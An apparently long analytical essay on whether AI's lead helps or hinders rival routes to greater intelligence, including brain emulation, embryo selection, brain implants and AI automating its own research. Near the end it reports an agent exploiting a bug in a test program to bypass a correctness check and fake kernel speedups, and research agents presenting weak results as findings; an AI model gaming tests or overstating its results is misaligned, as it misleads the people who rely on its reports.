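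Over about five years, researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded some 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva as it responded to various tests, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million. In March 2025 they released the recordings as a public test of how well software can forecast the fish's brain activity. Google Research reports that the first methods beat simple baselines but leave room for improvement. The researchers expected to complete the fish's wiring diagram in 2026, which should let them measure how much data on the connections improves the forecasts.

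### How neurons and synapses change

Synapses in the brain strengthen or weaken over seconds to hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days or weeks. Most emulation work leaves out the slower changes, which is like using an AI model without ever training it further. According to djbinder, such a "frozen" emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

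Small errors in the rules for these changes might do a lot of harm. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory by acting on particular molecules, and lack of sleep interferes with the protein production that stabilizes memories. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. djbinder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be coherent but would gradually diverge from the original person, as if drugged. The analogy is loose, since patients recover partly because the rest of the brain adapts, and that adaptation depends on the same rules.

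The rules by which synapses change are very difficult to measure directly. Microscopes that can see a whole synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same synapse change over a day inside an intact brain. They can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine each one at a different moment. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain.

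AI could choose more informative experiments, but the neurons used in them would still take one to three months to mature. AI could help more with computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. A simulated measurement records every step of the process. With current software, it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could make it far cheaper. Laboratories would still have to check the results against living cells.

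Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved whether a faithful emulation must include biological details such as hormones, electrical connections between neurons, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). They recommend settling this in worms, fish and flies before anyone pays to emulate a mammal's brain. This is sensible because a small brain costs much less to rescan if the first attempt leaves something out.

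### Running the model

The computing problem looks easier because AI companies have already paid for the hardware. A gaming computer can run a simple model of all the neurons in a fly's brain. Schons estimates that the simplest model of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics chips, and the simplest model of a human brain about 20,000. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, 120 times slower than real time. The model demonstrated scale but was far from an emulation, because the researchers had guessed the detailed wiring from a coarse scan of one author's brain and included only about a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses.

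For a more realistic model, djbinder starts from the human brain's 170 trillion synapses. If a computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, it must do about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. This work cannot use the fast matrix units on an AI chip, so the arithmetic alone would occupy about 200,000 NVIDIA H100s, and moving the data would take even more.

Most of those updates would achieve nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would need so much less computation that memory would become the limit. The computer has to store the strength and recent history of every synapse, including idle ones. That takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill about 38,000 chips. djbinder estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. The lower figure assumes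 that the program could discard many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has tested.

At $2 an hour per chip, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a skilled office worker. Running the emulation faster would spread the cost over more work, but the chips must finish one step for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time and exchange signals before starting the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the neuron calculations already take 11. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10, which is too short for those calculations. An emulation running on 20,000 chips at five times human speed would cost $8,000 per hour of work, 40 times as much as the office worker.

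AI's lead both helps and hinders whole brain emulation when it comes to hardware. Demand for AI has paid for chips, high-bandwidth memory and data centres that neuroscientists could never have afforded. But anyone running an emulation would have to compete with AI companies to rent this hardware, and the emulation would use it less efficiently than a transformer does. This competition will matter only once someone has a model of a human brain worth running, which is a distant prospect because the necessary biological data are missing.

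### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

Fly models can already reproduce some behaviour. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the complete fly connectome to build a model of how the brain responds to sugar. Its simulated neurons fired much like real ones, and it correctly predicted aspects of feeding and grooming. The group had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, so the model could not fly, court or learn. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists have models of particular regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Google has begun mapping a small section of a mouse brain, and an American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

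Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. The Allen Institute gives the same range, but one of its scientists is an author of the 2025 report, so its estimate is not independent. Schons also gives optimistic estimates for a mouse and a human, which assume that a small emulation succeeds first. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and the work could take much longer.

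| First emulation | Optimistic cost | Cost if ten times higher | Optimistic date | Date with Schons's extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About $1 billion | About $10 billion | 2030s | 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions | Hundreds of billions | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

The human estimate assumes that technology will get cheaper. Schons calculates that at today's prices for microscopes and storage, a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than his optimistic budget for the entire emulation. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains, so they would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

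These dates assume that AI speeds up only parts of the work. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and require skills that take years to learn. The speed-up formula for a trailing technology supports this doubt, since the total time can't be shorter than the time needed for a stage that AI barely affects.

Djbinder asks instead how long emulation would take if AGI already existed, and assumes that AI would soon be able to remove every non-physical obstacle. Learning the rules of change would then take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. These steps must happen largely in sequence, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. The post's own estimates are about six months at the very optimistic limit and more than twelve months realistically,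 although its summary mentions several years.

The one-year estimate is better read as a minimum than a central forecast. Scanning a brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes of a type nobody makes yet, and manufacturers build only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The estimate also leaves out any delay between AGI and the far more capable AI it relies on, and a cautious team might want to test the method on monkeys first.

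The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. If AGI arrived in 2035 and emulation followed two or three years later, AI would have come first but also brought emulation forward, to about a decade before Schons's optimistic date. For emulation to come first, AGI would probably have to take until at least the late 2040s, and most of Schons's optimistic assumptions would have to hold. If AGI came first, an emulation's labour would be hard to sell in competition with AI at djbinder's prices. AI would then have pre-empted emulation, which would lose its purpose as a route to superintelligence even as it became technically possible. Doctors and neuroscientists would still have reasons to want emulations, such as testing treatments for brain diseases.

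### Has AI taken emulation's money and people?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software included. Funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, by djbinder's guess.

Whole brain emulation is such a small field that losing even a few dozen people could hurt it badly. Many of its researchers know how to train neural networks or program graphics chips, and an AI company could pay them far more than a university. Some have probably moved to AI already, but there seems to be no published count. At least one prominent researcher, Philip Shiu, has moved deeper into emulation. After leading the work on the Berkeley fly model, he joined Eon Systems, which aims to emulate a human brain.

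Emulation's small budget is not good evidence that AI has crowded it out either. Emulation was largely theoretical in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their roadmap for it, and AI had nothing like its present lead. Governments and charities pay for much of the neuroscience that emulation depends on, while the money in AI comes mostly from investors and company revenues. Few of those investors would have funded emulation research if the AI boom hadn't happened. Google pays for a connectomics team and gives away some of its tools, so at least one leading AI company is directly supporting the field.

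AI has also given people a reason to work on emulation. Schons writes that he took it up mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, hoping that models built from human brains would share human values. He is now less sure of this because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on the benefits to science and medicine. Backers who care only about AI risk could withdraw their support years before AGI arrives.

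## Does AI's lead help or hinder the enhancement of human intelligence?

AI's lead has helped brain-computer interfaces, mainly by improving the software that interprets brain signals. It has done less for genetic enhancement, because a child takes about two decades to grow up however good AI becomes. Its effect on collective intelligence is harder to judge, since nobody has a good measure of how intelligent a large organisation is. There is little evidence that AI has held back any of these routes so far.

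### How much embryo selection could raise IQ

In embryo selection, a fertility clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and transfers the one with the most promising genes. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by studying people who have given a DNA sample and taken a test. Adding up the effects of an embryo's variants gives a polygenic score, which predicts its IQ.

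The average gain over picking an embryo at random is:

expected best of n draws from a standard normal distribution × spread of predicted IQ among siblings

If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 5 IQ points on average over the average embryo. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the score's predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, across the population. Siblings' predicted IQs have about half that variance because they have the same parents, so their standard deviation is 4.7 ÷ √2, or 3.4 points. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 5 points.

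| Embryos | Score explains 10% of variance | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 18.8 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, as in the last column, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. A score could explain 50% of the variance only if genes accounted for at least half of the differences in IQ and the score captured nearly all of their effects. Even so, they expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years, and larger effects to build up over several generations.

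Estimates based on real scores are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis from 2016–17, estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score then available, and a ceiling of about 9 for scores based on common variants. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points with newer data. It also reports that one person's results on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. This comparison is a good warning to individual parents, though a little unfair to selection across many children, where test errors cancel out and genetic gains do not. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child selected from ten embryos using the 10% score would outscore an unselected sibling only about 64% of the time.

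A polygenic score may also predict less well within families than in the population. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies mistook social advantages for genetic effects, because certain variants were more common in well-off groups. The part of a score that reflects social advantage can't help anyone choose between embryos that will have the same parents and home. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether the sibling with the higher score also does better.

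One commercial score explains about 16% of the variance in a 13-question British reasoning test, and its effect is about 12% weaker between siblings. That implies a gain of roughly 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, or 7 after correcting for the test's unreliability. The company has kept part of its method secret, so outsiders cannot fully verify these results. The score also works less well for people whose ancestors were not European. Its effect was about two thirds as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and about 59% as large in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small.

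### Can AI speed up genetic enhancement?

AI can help improve the scores. The company behind the 16% score used a neural network to fill in missing test results in its British data. But geneticists mainly need more people who have both given DNA and taken a long, reliable intelligence test. Software could make such tests cheaper to run, but hundreds of thousands of volunteers would still have to take them.

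More embryos would help too, with diminishing returns. Going from ten to a hundred adds only about 3 IQ points with the 10% score, and IVF patients often have fewer than ten usable embryos. Iterated embryo selection would avoid this limit. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, select again and repeat. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but nobody has produced a human baby this way. AI might help find the right chemical conditions for growing human eggs and sperm, but the cells would still need time to mature in each round.

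The public may not want intelligence enhancement either. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. It adds that Shulman and Bostrom found similar attitudes to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

Gene editing could in principle go beyond the best combination of genes that two parents could produce. But each variant has such a small effect that an editor would have to change a great many. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, an embryo-testing company, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, which competes with editing, but he has no obvious reason to be wrong about the technical difficulty.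 An editor also needs to know which variants cause higher intelligence and which are merely located near the ones that do, whereas selection works with either.

AI could help more with editing than with selection. In 2024 the company Profluent used a language model trained on proteins to design a gene editor that worked in human cells, and in 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts how small changes in DNA affect gene activity. Neither tool can show that a heavily edited embryo would grow into a healthy adult. Many countries also ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to try it.

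The slowest step in this route is waiting for the children to grow up. If better methods need ten years of laboratory work and the first children then need 20 years to become adults, an AI that finished the laboratory work instantly would cut the total only from 30 years to 20. That would still leave plenty of time for AI to pre-empt this route.

Selected children would also be too few to matter much. A gain of 5 points roughly triples a child's chance of an IQ above 145, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 250. If one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 2%.

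### What brain implants can do now

Adults can use brain implants, so this route does not have to wait for a generation to grow up. A typical implant records electrical signals from neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns them into commands. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes and other devices have a few hundred, so all of them record only a minute fraction of the brain's activity.

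According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, only 10–15% of the electrodes worked in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, after some threads pulled out of his brain tissue. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, reports that later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

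Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. Ten bits a second means picking one target out of 1,024 every second. Popular Science reports that three volunteers with brain implants reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second in a 2017 Stanford study. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32. Tesla Mag gives 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse, so the best implant users now match or slightly beat ordinary computer users at this task. But tripling the record took nine years, and able-bodied people can get similar results from a mouse without brain surgery. Linguists estimate that ordinary speech conveys about 39 bits a second.

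Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second from the company's own implant. The company measured this in sheep by playing them sequences of tones and decoding the response in the part of the brain that handles hearing. The result shows how much information the device can pick up, not how much a person can deliberately send. If the device is no longer the limit, adding electrodes may not make a healthy user much faster.

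### Where AI has helped implants

Brain signals drift as electrodes shift and neurons change, so users have to recalibrate the software regularly by making or imagining set movements. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants to turn the drifting signals into a stable form. Much of this data had gone unused because nobody had labelled it in detail, according to Łysoń's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). LLMs also learn from unlabelled data, so this is a direct spillover from AI, the leading route. By Neuralink's own account, in a post quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), calibration fell from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week for some users.

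Language models help by correcting the decoder's errors, since some sequences of words are far more likely than others. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed by attempting finger movements. The faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

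Speech is faster. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* credits machine learning and a predictive model for an earlier result at Stanford. The decoders have also become reliable enough for daily life. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who used a speech implant at home for two years without researchers present and works full time.

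These implants restore abilities that most people already have. Conversation usually runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly through any of them than by talking.

AI agents could make a slow brain-computer connection more useful, because a short command can start a long task. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant in a speech trial can give instructions through his implant to an agent based on Grok, an LLM. Neuralink has published no data on how well this works. This ability could be very valuable to someone who cannot speak or move, but a healthy person can give the same agent the same instructions aloud. Better AI therefore makes implants more useful but weakens the case for using them to enhance healthy people.

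Enhancing intelligence would probably mean improving memory or reasoning, and decoding brain signals is of limited help with that. Engineers can train a speech decoder because they know which sentence the patient was trying to say, but nobody knows the correct output for a half-formed idea. The implant would also have to write signals to the brain as well as read them. Neuroscience has not yet solved these problems, though AI might eventually help.

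### Surgery and trials

Surgery and testing determine how quickly brain implants reach people. In January 2025 Neuralink had three patients, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's two American studies had room for about eight. Implanting one of these devices usually requires opening the skull. Neuralink uses a robot to insert the threads, but surgeons still operate on each patient.

ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run tally, compares the number of implants with plans that the company had shown investors by 2023.

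| Year | Planned implants | Actual implants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | 27 | 16 |
| 2026 | 79 | At least 11 by November |

The 2026 figure follows from the company's statement in November that it had worked with more than 30 participants. Participant numbers can rise quickly once a trial opens. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that one London hospital operated on seven people between October and December 2025, nearly half of that year's total. Manufacturing may be the next constraint. Carolina Aguilar, who runs a rival company, told The Debrief that "high-volume" production realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, rising toward the low thousands.

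In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start what the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial designed to support an application for approval. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has not approved the implant. AI can analyse a trial's results in minutes, but showing that a device is safe after five years in the brain still requires someone to have had one for that long.

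A brain implant would be harder to justify for healthy people. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept brain surgery to regain the use of a computer, whereas a healthy volunteer would risk bleeding or infection for little benefit. Regulators would probably want much longer safety records before approving implants for healthy people. Using AI to design devices that need no open surgery might therefore do more for enhancement than another improvement in decoding.

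### Money from AI's founders

Some of the money for brain-computer interfaces comes from people who became known or rich through technology and AI. Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, started Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance's *The Merge*. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, an interface company co-founded by Sam Altman. Merge Labs raised about $250 million and hopes to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue.

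Some investment in brain-computer interface companies may be spillover from the AI boom, though the boom may not have caused all of it. Neuralink is older than the boom, and Musk was already rich from other businesses. Merge Labs is a clearer case because an AI company invested in it. The boom may also cause interface companies to lose some of their machine-learning engineers, because AI companies can pay more.

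### Does AI make groups more intelligent?

The internet has already made it easy for people to share information. Groups are more often held back because members distrust one another, have reasons to hide what they know, or cannot agree on what to do. AI can help with some of these problems. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that people with opposing political views could endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

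AI can also make a group's members think too much alike. In another 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an LLM, but those stories were more similar to one another. A group that relies on one model could lose the variety that makes pooling ideas worthwhile.

Both experiments involved short tasks, and neither shows whether AI helps a large organisation do better research. AI probably helps more with poor communication than with poor incentives, since a company that profits from keeping a secret will still keep it. If AI agents take over most of a group's thinking, the result belongs more to the AI route than to human enhancement.

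### The "intelligence sequencing" claim

*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that AGI and "decentralised collective intelligence" (DCI) are mutually exclusive. In DCI, many semi-independent participants solve problems together without central control. Williams predicts that if AGI comes first, a few powerful systems will compete for resources and make cooperation unworkable, whereas cooperation will sustain itself if DCI comes first. Because Williams considers either outcome irreversible past a certain threshold, the preprint recommends delaying AGI.

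The argument assumes that AGI will be centralised and competitive and that DCI will be cooperative, but neither has to be true. Several companies could develop AGI at once, or people could use it to coordinate better. A decentralised network can also be fiercely competitive, as many markets are.

Williams offers three mathematical models. One describes how centralised intelligence is at a given time, S, and how it changes under outside influences, λ:

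dS/dt = f(S, λ)

The preprint never specifies the function f. It asserts that f has thresholds beyond which change is irreversible, so the equation restates the conclusion without supporting it.

The next model comes from evolutionary game theory. Let x be the share of participants who cooperate, and let P_C and P_D be the payoffs from cooperating and competing:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

If the payoffs are fixed, the strategy with the higher payoff takes over from any starting point. Cooperation would spread from 1% of participants to nearly all of them if it had the higher payoff, however long competition had dominated. An early lead matters only if the payoffs depend on x, the share of participants who cooperate. For example, if cooperation's payoff advantage, P_C − P_D, equals x − 0.5, cooperation grows when more than half of participants cooperate and shrinks when fewer do. That would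 produce lock-in, but Williams does not show that the payoffs depend on x in this way.

In the remaining model, newcomers join the AGI network with a probability equal to its share of existing connections:

k_AGI ÷ (k_AGI + k_DCI)

If each newcomer adds one connection, the process works like David's urn, and the long-run shares can settle anywhere. Suppose AGI starts with nine connections and DCI with one. AGI's long-run share will average 90%, but DCI will end up with less than 1% in only about 9% of cases. The monopoly that Williams predicts would require newcomers to favour the larger network more than in proportion to its share.

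No data support the claim. Williams says the ideas came from an "internal visualization" of intelligence, not from formal models, and proposes three kinds of future test. Simulations of competing AI systems would show only what follows from the payoffs the programmer chose. Historical cases of lock-in would help more, but the best-known ones are disputed and concern products such as keyboards. The most relevant test would use a dataset, which the preprint describes but does not provide, to track where researchers, institutions and computing power go over time and whether early centralisation attracts more of them.

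## Will AI that does research strengthen the lead or open other routes?

AI companies now use their models to do research on the next ones. This gives the leading route a new source of increasing returns, because a better model helps to build its successor. But AI agents could also work on rival designs, brain emulation or genetics, and could make it easier to switch to them. So far the boost to the leading route is probably larger, mainly because the companies with the best agents use them to improve their own models.

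### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. Some specialists who work on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions jointly with the company's coding agent.

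The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes about 80% of new code at Anthropic and that human review of that code has become the slowest step. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a company can produce far more of it without getting better models any sooner.

To measure progress directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed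 most of it to AI.

Two things weaken the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. If he is right, the secrecy also strengthens Anthropic's lead, because rivals cannot learn from its methods.

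Open-ended research is still much harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for graphics chips. They did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

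The agents proposed sensible directions, similar to those the human authors had followed. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. An agent that behaves like this judges unproven routes badly, because it gives up even sooner than Cowan's impatient planner, who abandoned a good technology after a few early failures.

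Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. An OpenAI model given one of the tests produced nearly all the same faults, so they were not specific to Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if:

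return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists set the return at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

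The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. In spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

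The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training, but the paper also cites a later estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process. With that figure the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research effort has instead been growing tenfold while algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to 32%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than it used to.

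Newer figures from Anthropic suggest a stronger effect. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. At the original threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points, so the latest gain was above the threshold if the newer model scores less than five points higher. But the figures come partly from informal polls, and in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Productivity at one's own tasks also overstates the gain in research, which needs experiments as well as labour.

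Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its published report leaves out much of its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

Any acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. These gains run out, as Amdahl's law implies, because the steps that agents barely improve soon take up most of the computing power. Until then, agents would improve the transformer much faster than they would find a replacement for it.

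Other routes also have feedback loops, but slower ones. People with enhanced intelligence could do better research on enhancement, but only once they had grown up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of delay as the time between an improvement and the resulting gain in research productivity. The delay may be only a few months for Anthropic, which finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026.

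### Could AI make existing methods too productive to leave?

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a walker who always goes downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Researchers improve the methods they know, and training, funding and peer review discourage them from starting over with different ones. One of his examples is geometric algebra, a mathematical language for physics from 1878. Physicists neglected it for most of a century in favor of vector calculus, which was less general but easier to teach.

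Mabrok thinks AI could make this problem worse. If it speeds up work within existing methods, researchers give up more results when they stop to develop a new one. Whether the problem gets worse depends on what else AI speeds up. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 results a year from its present method and could get 150 from a new one, but only after three years of retooling with no results.

| What AI does | Results lost while retooling | Extra results per year afterwards | Years needed to recover the loss |
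|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| Triples output of the old method only | 900 | None (150 fewer) | Never |
| Triples output of both methods | 900 | 150 | 6 |
| Triples output of both and cuts retooling to one year | 300 | 150 | 2 |

AI amplifies lock-in when it helps an established method more than a new one. This is likely at first, because AI learns from existing data and publications, and the established method has far more of both. Mabrok asserts that the great majority of AI work in science reinforces existing methods, but he gives no count. He also assumes that a better method usually exists, which is hard to show before someone has found it.

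He also sees ways for AI to help science out of the valley. AI could match abandoned theories in its training data with today's unsolved problems, and it could translate results from one mathematical language into another. He adds that AI has no career to protect. That is true, but companies train models on text that people wrote and often on people's judgments of quality, so a model may pick up a field's preferences even without career incentives.

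### Agents that make switching cheaper

Programmers have already used AI to make it easier to move software between chips. In December 2025 Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system could write kernels for NVIDIA's chips, AMD's and its own. The work took hours instead of weeks, and the system solved all 250 problems in a public test set. This makes programmers less dependent on NVIDIA's CUDA platform, although the figures are Meta's own.

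Such claims need checking. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its agent had made some NVIDIA kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that some of the gains were false, and the company admitted that the agent had exploited a bug in the test program to avoid the correctness check.

AI has also helped to design chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip. Google adopted the change after verifying that the circuit still worked. Google's AlphaChip has arranged components on several generations of the company's chips. Outside engineers who tried to reproduce its published results disputed that AlphaChip beat existing software, and Google replied that the engineers had not trained it properly.

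AI systems can also search for new network designs. In July 2025, researchers in China reported that their system, ASI-Arch, had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 promising designs. All were forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the attention used in transformers. The tests used small models, so they do not show whether any of these designs would work at the size of a leading model.

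These systems all worked on problems that a computer could score automatically, and most of the results help transformers or something close to them. AlphaEvolve also made one kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. So far, the evidence that AI has made switching easier is clearer for chip suppliers than for routes.

The same skills could also help a more distant rival. A team with an unusual design could ask an agent to write kernels for it like those transformers already have, which would make its first tests fairer. Agents could also write software for a clockless or analogue chip before the chip exists, but the team would still have to pay a factory to make the chip and wait for it to arrive.

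### Who decides what the agents work on?

If AI speeds up all routes equally, their order does not change. Suppose the leading design needs 10 more years to reach advanced intelligence and a rival needs 15. AI agents that double the speed of both would cut these times to 5 and 7.5 years. If companies used the agents only on the leading design, the times would be 5 and 15 years. If they used them only on the rival, it would finish in 7.5 years, before the leading design, which would still need 10. The result depends on who controls the agents and what the research needs besides them.

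AI research needs a great deal of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other development rather than final training runs. An agent can suggest thousands of designs, but someone has to choose which ones to train. The same paper cites an inconclusive attempt to measure whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. The researchers evidently value the agents highly, but may find computing power harder to spare than colleagues.

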